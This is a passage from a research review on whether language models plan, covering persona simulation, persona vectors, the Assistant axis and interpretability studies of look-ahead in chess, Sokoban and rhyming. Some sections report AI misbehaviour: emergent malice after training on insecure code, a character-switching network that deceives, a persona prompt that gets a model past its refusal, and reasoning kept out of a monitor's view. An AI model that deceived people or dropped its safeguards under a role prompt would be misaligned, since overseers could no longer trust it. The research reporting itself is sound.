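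| Recalls a search method | Succeeds if the search is short enough | Succeeds if the search is short enough | Succeeds if the search is short enough |
| Runs a planner built by training | Succeeds if the search is short enough | Succeeds if the search is short enough | Succeeds if the search is short enough |

The last two rows are identical, so no test of this type can distinguish between a search method learned from a book and one that training built into the network. Recipes are easier to detect because they stop working when a problem no longer suits them. The long plans for stacks with two goal blocks, o1-preview's plans for impossible problems and the weak results in Sokoban all look like failures of this kind. But a planner with a small search budget would also do badly in Sokoban and might miss that a goal is impossible. Tests that change only the objective, and keep the names and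 rules the same, can separate these explanations better, because a recipe for reaching a goal usually contains no instructions for reaching it at the lowest cost.

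## Persona simulation: goals that belong to a simulated character

A model might also pursue a prompted goal because it is predicting the words of someone who has that goal. Much of its training text comes from people who wanted to sell a car, win an argument or get a program to run, and a good prediction of what they wrote next has to fit their goals. *Persona simulation* means predicting what a certain character would say or do. On this account, a new prompt gives the model a new character to simulate, and the goal changes with the character.

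### The prompt as evidence about its author

A language model trains on text, not on the beliefs and wishes of the people who wrote it. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word still sometimes forms a partial representation of what the writer believes, wants and intends, and that this representation affects what the model writes.

Andreas demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. He trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles without any information about who wrote each one.

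Suppose the sets of statements A and B are the same size and don't overlap. If an article opens with a statement from A, its author can't believe only B. An author who believes only A is twice as likely to pick that statement as one who believes both sets, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the author believes only A. Each further statement from A doubles the odds, which reach 32 to 1 after five statements. The chance that the sixth statement will come from B is then 1.5%.

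The trained network behaved as if it did this calculation. A simple linear formula applied to its internal state after the fifth statement identified the type of author in 98% of new articles. No method could do better under the assumptions above, because one in sixteen authors who believe everything will draw all five statements from the same set by chance. When Andreas set the network's state to its average for A-believers, it wrote like an A-believer 89% of the time.

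Similar results exist for real text. Andreas describes how Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of one artificial neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer liked the product, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write positive or negative reviews. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) reports that in six models, a linear formula applied to the internal activity could distinguish users who shared their work for recognition from those who wanted an evaluation. The models still often criticized the code of a person who only wanted to show it off, so a model can represent a person's aim without acting on it. Pushing the models' activity along a closely related direction produced the intended reply as effectively as an explicit instruction did.

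The encyclopedia calculation carries over to goals. Let c stand for a character, including what that character wants. A model that predicts perfectly gives each possible continuation the probability

P(next | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(next | text, c),

where the sum runs over all characters. The first factor is the probability of each character given the text so far. The second is the probability that this character would continue in that way.

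A story begins with the usual blocks, C on A and B on the table, and Maya first moves C to the table. She may want a tower of A on B on C, or only B on C. Someone who only wanted B on C would normally put it there immediately. Suppose such a person moves C to the table first 10% of the time, while someone building the tower does so 90% of the time. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that Maya wants the tower is now 90%. She then puts B on C, which fits either goal, so the model should predict with 90% probability that she will put A on B next, and with 10% that she will stop.

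A user who states the goal supplies much stronger evidence of the same kind. In both cases, though, the prediction depends on knowing which moves serve which goal. That knowledge is part of the second factor, and the formula does not specify how a network would compute it.

### One simulator, many characters

The best-known version of this view is *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted on LessWrong in September 2022. Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam, though a wrong answer is still the student's mistake. In the same way, janus argues, the trained network is a simulator, the characters in its text are *simulacra*, and beliefs and goals belong to the characters. One network can write both sides of a quarrel, and it will end the scene even if neither character has reached their goal.

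Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopted the idea and illustrated it with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a model that only writes visible replies doesn't commit to one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of a model's character, in that the conversation rules out some characters but leaves a range of others open. They add that a model could commit to an object by recording its choice in hidden text, which today's reasoning models can do.

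They conclude that the simulator has no goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". But they were writing about base models, which have only been pretrained, and they warn that the distinction between the simulator and its characters may start to break down after reinforcement learning, which current assistants have had a great deal of.

### From many characters to one assistant

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extended the view to those assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a network a range of possible characters and that later training works like evidence about one of them, the Assistant. If developers train the model to give reply y to message x, every version of the Assistant that would have said y becomes more probable, and the others less probable. On this view, one can predict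 what the finished system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

Persona simulation explains some odd results. Training a model to slip security holes into code when given ordinary programming requests can also lead it to write that it wants to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. The effect goes away if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, because a helpful person would also comply. In another experiment, a model trained on old-fashioned names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38.

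A reader of the post objected that a model that stayed friendly after the training would also have looked like a confirmation, since most insecure code comes from careless programmers. A co-author replied that the training examples look deliberate, and that what matters is whether malice becomes more common. The reader admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. These experiments are good evidence that traits and goals come in bundles that match kinds of people, but they don't bear on how a model works out a way to reach a goal once it has one.

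### Characters as directions in the network

Researchers can also look for characters inside a model, using a basic method described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). At a given layer, the network's activity on each token is a long list of numbers, h. Researchers average h over replies that show a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average over replies that don't. The difference is a *persona vector*, v. Adding αv to h while the model writes strengthens the trait if α is positive and suppresses it if α is negative.

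According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. These vectors tracked changes in character caused by either prompts or further training, which supports the idea that both act on the same set of characters.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped characters on a larger scale in three open-weight models. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and jester to ghost and hive. For each role they combined five descriptions with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies, then averaged the network's activity over the replies that took on the role. These averages differed most along a line from fantastical characters to evaluators and consultants, with the model's default Assistant close to the professional end. Subtracting the average activity across roles from the default Assistant's activity gives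 a direction called the Assistant axis.

Pushing a model away from the Assistant end of the axis made it more likely to identify as the character it was playing. When Qwen was playing a debugger and was asked its name, it normally gave its real one, but after a push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. The axis also worked in base models, where a push towards the Assistant end made the text describe more helpful professions and fewer religious callings. Later training therefore seems to build on a type of human character that the model had already learned in pretraining.

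A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, as we would expect if each message were new evidence about who is speaking. Coding conversations kept the models near the Assistant end, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved them away from it.

Lu and colleagues then stopped the models from drifting. Whenever the activity along the axis v fell below a threshold τ, they raised it to τ:

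h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h points along v, which has length 1. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is above 5, nothing changes. Applying the formula cut harmful replies to prompts that set up a villainous character by nearly 60%, while scores for mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence stayed about the same.

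The evidence that character and ability are separate parts of the network is limited. Differences among characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity during ordinary conversations, and the researchers think much of the rest concerns content and grammar. But the ability tests used ordinary questions, which the models would have answered as the Assistant anyway. Keeping a model close to the Assistant on these questions therefore shows little about how well it would do mathematics as a ghost or a jester.

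### The coin that favours the Assistant

If a trained assistant were still a pure predictor of text, it would give heads and tails about equal probability when predicting a fair coin flip. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message in which a user flips a coin to choose a task for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the coin landed heads, the model would calculate the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, one of its favourite tasks, and if it landed tails, the model would write a program to poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

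The researchers repeated the test with 50 combinations of tasks and coin sides. The trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the side that led to the task it preferred, while the base model it was trained from usually gave each side about 50%. The model was predicting the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's own turns.

Marks and colleagues set out several views that could explain the coin result. At one extreme, the network is a *shoggoth*, a monster from horror fiction, which has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask that it could drop. On this view, the network itself has come to share the Assistant's preferences. At the other extreme, the network is like an *operating system*, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. The coin result then occurs because the Assistant's traits leak into everything the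 network writes. They also consider that the network may have learned to tell stories in which things turn out as the Assistant would like.

Marks and colleagues don't think the existing evidence decides among these views. One point against the shoggoth view is that trained models usually show no consistent goals outside a conversation. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it treated the request as part of a file and completed the file. They expect that much heavier reinforcement learning could create goals that belong to no character, although they had not noticed the persona view becoming a worse guide during 2025, when such training increased a lot.

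The coin test also has limited value for the planner question, because a preference without any plan is enough to make "heads" more likely than "tails".

### A goal that no character has

Between the two extremes lies the *router* view, on which later training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. *The Persona Selection Model* gives the example of a company that trains its assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn to do three things:

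1. Keep a stock of characters with different personalities and interests.
2. Estimate, all the time, how likely it is that the user is getting bored.
3. Switch to another character when the estimate gets high enough.

Suppose each character a model can play has a 20% chance of interesting any given user. A model that always plays the same character keeps 20% of its users. If it can try five characters before a user leaves, and the chances are independent, it keeps 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The system as a whole then behaves as though it wants to hold people's attention, even if one character only wants to talk about football and another about cooking.

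Marks and colleagues describe this as effectively a search over characters, but it works by trial and error on a real user. None of the three steps involves predicting how the next character will do or comparing it with the others, so the loop needs only simple feedback, like a thermostat's.

A second example shows how a network that simulates characters could deceive people even if none of the characters it plays is lying. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a dishonest version of Alice, but it might equally learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob is telling the truth when he says he doesn't know about them.

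A router that selects which character to simulate could also produce prompt-retargetability without a planner. It would select a lawyer for a contract and a cook for a menu, and the model would apply that character's skills. The selection could be very simple, because the request usually makes the right character obvious. This works less well for requests that fit no profession, or several at once.

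### What computes the character's plan

A novelist who writes a scene about a fictional chess champion still has to come up with the champion's moves. She can look up an old game, apply some rules of thumb or work out the moves herself. A network that writes a good plan for a simulated engineer also has to produce the plan by some method. Persona simulation explains why the plan serves the engineer's goal, but it does not explain which method the network used.

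On the simulator view, a character can search by writing out its reasoning, while the network only ever predicts the next word. Janus lists "Does GPT search?" among the questions that stop being confusing once we separate the network from its characters. A great deal of planning in current models does happen this way, but some part of the network still has to choose each thought the character writes down. The separation also matters less for plans than for feelings, because a simulated planner's solution to the blocks problem works on real blocks. Shanahan and colleagues similarly concede that when agents can send email or spend money, the difference between acting and playing at acting begins to look "a little moot".

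Marks and colleagues come closest to describing the mechanism when they call persona simulation a sort of "meta-agency". In pretraining, the network has to predict many kinds of people pursuing their goals in many circumstances. They argue that this gives it a flexible way to pursue goals, which later training can reuse with whatever aims and beliefs the developers choose. They compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different vertebrates.

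Every simulated character could share one planner, which would take in that character's beliefs and desires and produce a plan. This resembles the psychological model that Andreas uses, where beliefs and desires together produce intentions. The argument for a shared planner is strong. If each of Lu's 275 roles could attempt 1,000 kinds of task, storing every combination would take 275,000 pieces, while storing the roles and abilities separately would take 1,275. A network that can write a pirate who repairs engines, without having read about one, presumably represents pirates separately from engine repair.

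But it's an argument for sharing *abilities*, and the 1,000 abilities could be separate amortized skills rather than uses of a single planner. "Meta-agency" would then mean a large collection of skills together with a way of telling which ones a given person would use.

Fiction gives this second reading some support, because most characters do what people like them usually do. Marks and colleagues quote a story by a base model in which Linda asks David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job, and he writes her a lukewarm one. The plot is coherent and David's behaviour serves his goal, but the plot is also familiar, and a model trained on enough office dramas could write it without weighing his options. Text also tends to contain people's decisions without the thinking that led to them, so training a model to predict text rewards any shortcut from the situation to the decision.

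A defender of the shared planner can argue that training text also includes people in situations where the usual response fails, and that predicting what a clever person does there takes more than habit. Andreas quotes an example from a version of GPT-3 in which Syd eats Lou's lunch and refills her lunchbox with food from a vending machine so that Lou won't notice. The plan depends on what Lou will see and believe. But it has only one step, and many stories describe people hiding what they did, so the example is consistent with both a shared planner and learned habits. To tell the two apart, a tester would need characters whose goals, beliefs and circumstances are each familiar but have never been combined before, in problems that no stock response fits.

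### Whether a character limits what a model can do

The competence a model shows depends on the character it is simulating, even when the model's own knowledge does not. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a scene in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted they would fall together. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, then added that this was wrong and explained why. The model had the right answer in both cases, but it gave Pat the prediction that fit the character.

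Playing a character can also bring out ability that a model otherwise withholds. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that a model refused a request until the prompt made it a medical researcher. It then wrote a detailed clinical document, and its ratings on two measures rose from 1 to 5, although the content was less well grounded. In another case, a model that had correctly returned only a search pattern broke the instructions by adding an explanation when it played an analyst. These are selected cases, but they are consistent with the idea that playing a character changes what the model tries to do.

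Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that personas gave models almost no average benefit on specialized tasks, and Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) reported that role-playing prompts can make reasoning worse. A large drop in performance would be hard to interpret, because the character may lack either skill or motivation. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) includes a persona that dislikes concentration and would rather do ten easy tasks than one hard one. A model that gave up on a ten-block problem while playing this persona might still be able to solve it.

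Marks and colleagues point out that assistants with advanced mathematical abilities have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. No plausible expert would make that mistake, so they attribute it to the network's failure to simulate the expert accurately. Their explanation implies that simulating a character can't give a network skills it lacks.

The simulated characters don't set the upper limit on a model's skills either. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument, but points out that the training data contains no examples of a superintelligent AI, so a model that reached that level would have to extrapolate. It raises this as a worry about the resulting system's values, but the same gap applies to its skills. Models can now write original proofs in the voice of a brilliant mathematician, and to do this a network needs some way of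 finding the proofs.

Part of that ability may come from reinforcement learning, which doesn't need characters at all. Networks that started from random weights, with no human games to learn from, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. For language models the evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues, who found that models struggled to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text. This suggests that later training mostly draws out abilities the model already has from pretraining. But Marks and colleagues also cite Donoway and colleagues, who trained small language models on hard chess puzzles and found that the models seemed to gain abilities the base model lacked.

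## Search inside a single forward pass

A language model chooses each token in a single forward pass, whatever character it is simulating. Unless it writes out its reasoning, any planning would have to happen within those passes. Researchers have therefore studied how much planning is possible in one pass and whether trained networks do any.

### What a fixed stack of layers allows

In each layer of a transformer, attention first updates the list of numbers at each token with information from the lists at earlier tokens. A small network called an MLP then transforms each list separately. The next layer starts from the results, so information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A network with 93 layers repeats these steps 93 times per token.

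When processing a later token, the network can also use what it computed at earlier ones, so a model can prepare part of an answer several words in advance. But a layer can use only the results of the layers below it, even at earlier tokens. Preparing early therefore doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent steps, which grows only when the model writes a token and reads it back.

If each layer could look one step further along a route, a network would need 20 layers to look 20 steps ahead, each with its own copy of the operation. *Searching for Search* pointed out this drawback.

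A faster method merges sets of reachable places. Suppose nine towns lie in a row, joined by one-way roads, and the network stores at each town a set of towns that a driver can reach from there. At first, the set at town 1 contains only town 2, the set at town 2 contains only town 3, and so on. In each merge, the network finds the furthest town in each set and adds that town's own set. After one merge, town 1's set contains towns 2 and 3, and town 3's set contains towns 4 and 5. The second merge extends town 1's set to town 5, and the third extends it to town 9. Three merges therefore cover eight steps, and L merges cover up to 2ᴸ.

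### Networks trained to find routes

Small transformers can learn this method. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer networks to name the next place on a route, given a map of one-way roads, a start and a destination. Most random maps can be solved by looking only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them did badly on harder ones. A network trained on an even mixture of problems, with look-aheads of up to 20 steps, got nearly everything right. Six layers that each looked one step further could not have done this, even working from both ends of the route.

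To find the method, the researchers changed attention links one at a time on 2,000 new maps and traced the ones that mattered. The trained network produced most of its answers by merging sets of reachable places, as in the row of towns. The researchers found no such merging when they analyzed an untrained network the same way.

This network arguably meets the structural definition of search. Its candidates are the possible next places, and it picks one from which a driver can reach the destination. It uses the same weights whichever place on the map is the goal. Training can therefore produce a small goal-independent planner, at least when every goal is a place on a map.

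As the maps grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero, and larger networks were no easier to train on maps of a given size. The dependence on training data also matters for language models, because ordinary text probably resembles the random maps more than the even mixture. Writers seldom pose problems that require many steps of look-ahead without offering hints along the way.

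*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) confirms mathematically how much depth helps a model that explores a map one move per token and backs out of dead ends. On densely connected maps with N places, the size of a one-layer model must grow at least as fast as N², while a two-layer model needs only about N log N. For 1,000 places, that is roughly 1,000,000 against 10,000, ignoring constant factors. Each further layer doubles the distance the model can check before it moves. The paper also proves that training finds the two-layer solution, but only for a symmetrical set of maps and with the first layer fixed in advance.

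### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Researchers train route-finding networks on problems designed to require search. Two studies show that planning can also appear in game-playing networks trained only to play well.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess program built on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with a separate program that tries out lines of play. The researchers used only the network, a 15-layer transformer that picks a move in one pass. Even without the separate program, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They tested it on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not.

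In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this across all the puzzles, the researchers ran the network on each position and on a slightly altered version, then copied the activity at one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying the activity at the square where White's second move would land had an effect large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, would have cut it only to about 37%.

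They also trained a *probe*, a simple formula for predicting a fact from a network's activity. It predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which would make its look-ahead a search. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a great deal from position to position.

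Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) converted the activity after each of Leela's layers into a choice of move. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move but the final layer gave another. The same tests showed look-ahead working normally in these puzzles. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When the researchers pushed its activity away from a preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A network can therefore contain a working planner and still act on habit, so failure on a planning problem is weaker evidence against a planner than it seems.

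The strongest evidence of planning comes from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game. Using probes, they read off the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the board and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together, these directions made up a plan for the whole level. The agent built its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, it first planned an obvious route, then switched to a longer one when the first was blocked.

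To check that the plans controlled the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the probes' directions to the network's activity to make it plan the long route. For the agent's path, this worked in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, against about 30% for random directions. For the path of a box, it worked in 56% to 81%. The plans also improved when the agent stood still for five steps before moving, as we would expect if it were using the extra time to search.

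That improvement was possible because the network is recurrent. It runs its three layers three times per move and carries the results forward, so it can reuse one learned operation many times. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that isn't recurrent, and Leela isn't recurrent either, so a fixed stack of layers doesn't rule out planning.

These networks show that training can produce planning even when planning isn't an explicit training target. But each network has only one goal. A user can't ask Leela to lose its queen on purpose, because its input describes the board and has no place for a request.

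### How far ahead language models can look

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many steps a language model can look ahead without writing anything down. It uses star-shaped maps, in which several equally long branches lead out from a central point. Given the list of links and a target at the end of one branch, the model has to name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model can't use a shortcut and has to trace the links, usually back from the target.

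They trained each model on maps of one length only and told it only the right final answer, which makes the method hard to discover. They counted a model as able to handle a length if it reliably beat guessing with any number of branches:

| Model | Longest branch |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, after further training | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off | 7 |

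Larger models could handle more branches, but were little better with longer ones. Maps with two branches of six points have only 13 points, yet models that easily solved larger, shallower maps failed on them.

The architecture doesn't set these limits, since the six-layer networks of Saparov and colleagues looked 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to training. An even mixture of problems lets a network learn short routes first and extend the method, whereas a network that sees only long routes isn't rewarded until the whole method works. Models trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight points never did better than guessing, but some models trained on five points could then handle up to eight. When they failed on longer branches, they often named a point on the correct branch but stopped before reaching the centre. This accounted for 95% of the errors in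 Qwen2.5-7B. The models had evidently learned to work backwards from the target but couldn't take enough steps to reach the centre.

The same models had no trouble with 20 steps once they learned to write out the route, so the task itself is easy. A model that can look only a few steps ahead in each pass can still complete a long plan, as long as each choice depends only on the next few steps.

The seven-step result comes from one model in early 2026 and is not a fixed limit. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Look-ahead on star-shaped maps could still grow slowly, because these maps deliberately remove the background knowledge and familiar patterns that better pretraining supplies. Unwritten reasoning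 also includes more than search, so a model could improve at it by learning better amortized skills.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Tests on maps show what a model can do when a problem requires looking ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as it wrote rhyming couplets, to see whether a model plans when it writes ordinary text. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

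The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise the line and find a rhyme at the end. The "rabbit" activity also made the model more likely to write "like", which sets up the comparison. When they suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted activity for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. For example, it followed a first line about moonlight with one about the path of a lone white rabbit.

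This looks more like internal search than anything else in ordinary text generation, because the model holds two candidate endings at once and then writes towards one. But the experiments don't show that it judged how good a line each candidate would make. Both words might become active just because they rhyme with "grab it", and the model might then use the more active one. Lindsey and colleagues also found activity for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

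### Two conditions for latent planning

*Latent planning* needs a stricter definition than this, according to Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say that a model plans for a later word or concept only if it has an internal representation of it that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept later.
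- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned one fit.

Many earlier studies looked only for information about future words in a model's activity. Hanna and Ameisen explain why finding it isn't enough to show planning. The output of a model that always produces the same word, or that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, is predictable even if the model does no planning. A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. *Searching for Search* had raised a related worry about probes for chess concepts, since a probe that seems to detect whether the king is safe might only be counting the pieces on the board.

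A representation may cause a later word without any backward planning. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the next word, "is", would have been the same whatever the capital was, so the model did not choose it to lead to "Austin".

The counting example also weakens the evidence in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026). Yan and colleagues had two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, guess the heights of 60 random British adults in sequence. A formula applied to a model's activity predicted the next few guesses well but later ones poorly. Predictions eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, and by the end they were almost perfect for one model. Yan and colleagues conclude that models settle into a plan as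 they read more of their own text. But they always took each model's most probable next token, which tends to produce repetitive lists that are easy to predict even if the model has no plan.

#### Choosing between "a" and "an"

To test both conditions, Hanna and Ameisen used English articles, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" needs to represent "accountant" when it picks "an".

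They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on 458 sentences of this type, of which 105 called for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would score 77%, so they counted the two articles separately. All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Only the 14-billion-weight model did as well on "an", and the two smallest never wrote it. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failures, because on a similar task, models that could work out that one dog remained still wrote "there are 1 dog".

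The researchers then looked for the planned noun inside the network. The raw activity of an MLP is hard to interpret, because one number usually takes part in representing many things. They therefore used *transcoders*, separate networks that learn to imitate each MLP with a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec.

Here h is the list entering the MLP, and f sets negative values to zero. The W and b terms are weights the transcoder learns. Each entry in z is a *feature*. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. For each sentence, Hanna and Ameisen traced how features influenced one another and the final choice. In the financial-records sentence, features for "accountant" activated features that make "an" more likely.

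To test whether these planning features mattered, the researchers set them to zero in sentences the models had completed correctly. The models then chose "an" less often, while "a" was hardly affected. When the researchers multiplied the features by five in sentences the models had got wrong, the models chose "an" far more often. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Multiplying the planning features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-weight models, which suggests that they had an early version of the same mechanism.

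Most of the "accountant" feature's effect on the probability of "an" must pass through intermediate features, because the effect was much weaker when the researchers boosted the feature while holding all other features fixed. This counts against the simpler explanation that the feature raises the probability of "an" directly because the two words often appear together. The result is good evidence of latent planning, but only over a distance of one word.

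#### Little planning across a line of verse

To study longer distances, Hanna and Ameisen used couplets. They had a model write 985 opening lines on 43 topics, then asked each of the five models to add a second line. The larger models rhymed more than half the time. Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, they usually began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of the second line, features that detect when a line of verse is about to end drew on the rhyme sound stored at the end of the first line.

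They then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but this didn't make the new rhyme easier to reach, since the model found it just as often from the original words. The models therefore showed little sign of backward planning, though in a small minority of couplets the larger ones seemed to prepare a short phrase such as "in the night".

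Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so its mistake doesn't affect the text that follows. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own earlier words, which could create more pressure to plan.

### Evidence from smaller models

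Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, found planning in much smaller models. They tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion weights, applying the persona-vector method to rhymes instead of traits. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", for example, they changed its activity at a single token near the end of the first line. In all but the models worst at rhyming, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

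To test backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have made that rhyme more likely. When they had changed the rhyme, the filled-in word fitted the new rhyme about as often. The method also worked on questions, where steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" changed the article before that word from "an" to "a" in all 23 models.

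The two studies probably disagree about couplets partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a weak hint in the second could show up. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, whose rhyme could easily hide such a hint, and their rule for identifying rhyme features missed many of them. Both studies found stronger planning in larger models. Together, the results suggest that weak preparation for a coming word is common, but strong preparation over a whole line is rare in models of this size.

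### One planner or many circuits

Evidence for a goal-independent planner in a language model would have to show the same internal machinery serving largely unrelated goals, and none of this does so yet. A model that plans rhymes with one mechanism and articles with another has two separate skills that involve planning.

The few comparisons so far suggest that models use separate mechanisms for different kinds of planning. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the rhyme plan mainly to two attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. In four couplets, restoring only these two heads' altered activity reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. When the same method was applied to questions, these heads contributed little, and a different head seemed to matter most. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, although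 they noticed a common pattern in which features for the planned word activate others that prepare for it. They concluded that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the cases that come up most often in training, and do not acquire "a unified mechanism".

Language models do share machinery between unrelated tasks in other cases. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, and when the model predicted the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The same mechanism therefore serves different goals, but it doesn't compare plans, and neither does the helix that other models use for addition.

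A direct test would start with a language model that has been shown to look ahead in one task, such as finding a route. Researchers would find and disable the parts that compare its options, then give the model unrelated problems that also require looking ahead, such as scheduling a kitchen or proving a theorem. If the model failed at all of them but could still state the relevant facts and rules, that would be strong evidence for a shared planner. None of the studies described here did this. The comparisons between rhymes and questions come closest, but their goals consist of a single word or sound.

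The available tools also limit the evidence. Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, few exist for large open models, and outside researchers can't inspect the strongest commercial models. Most of the detailed evidence about latent planning therefore comes from models with 32 billion weights or fewer, while the strongest behavioural evidence of flexible goal pursuit comes from much larger models.

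## Search written out in the model's reasoning

The leading commercial models write out long reasoning before they answer a hard question, so their planning is no longer limited by a fixed number of layers. If each layer counts as one step, a single pass through a 93-layer network allows a chain of at most 93 dependent steps. A model that writes 1,000 tokens and reads each one back can chain up to 93,000. That is enough steps to propose a move, look at the result, decide it was a mistake and try another.

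However, each token in the chain can carry at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, so a long chain works only if the model writes out its intermediate results.

### A trace on the blocks problem

In the running example, C starts on A, B is on the table, and the goal is A on B on C. A model's reasoning could go like this:

| Written reasoning | Part of the search |
|---|---|
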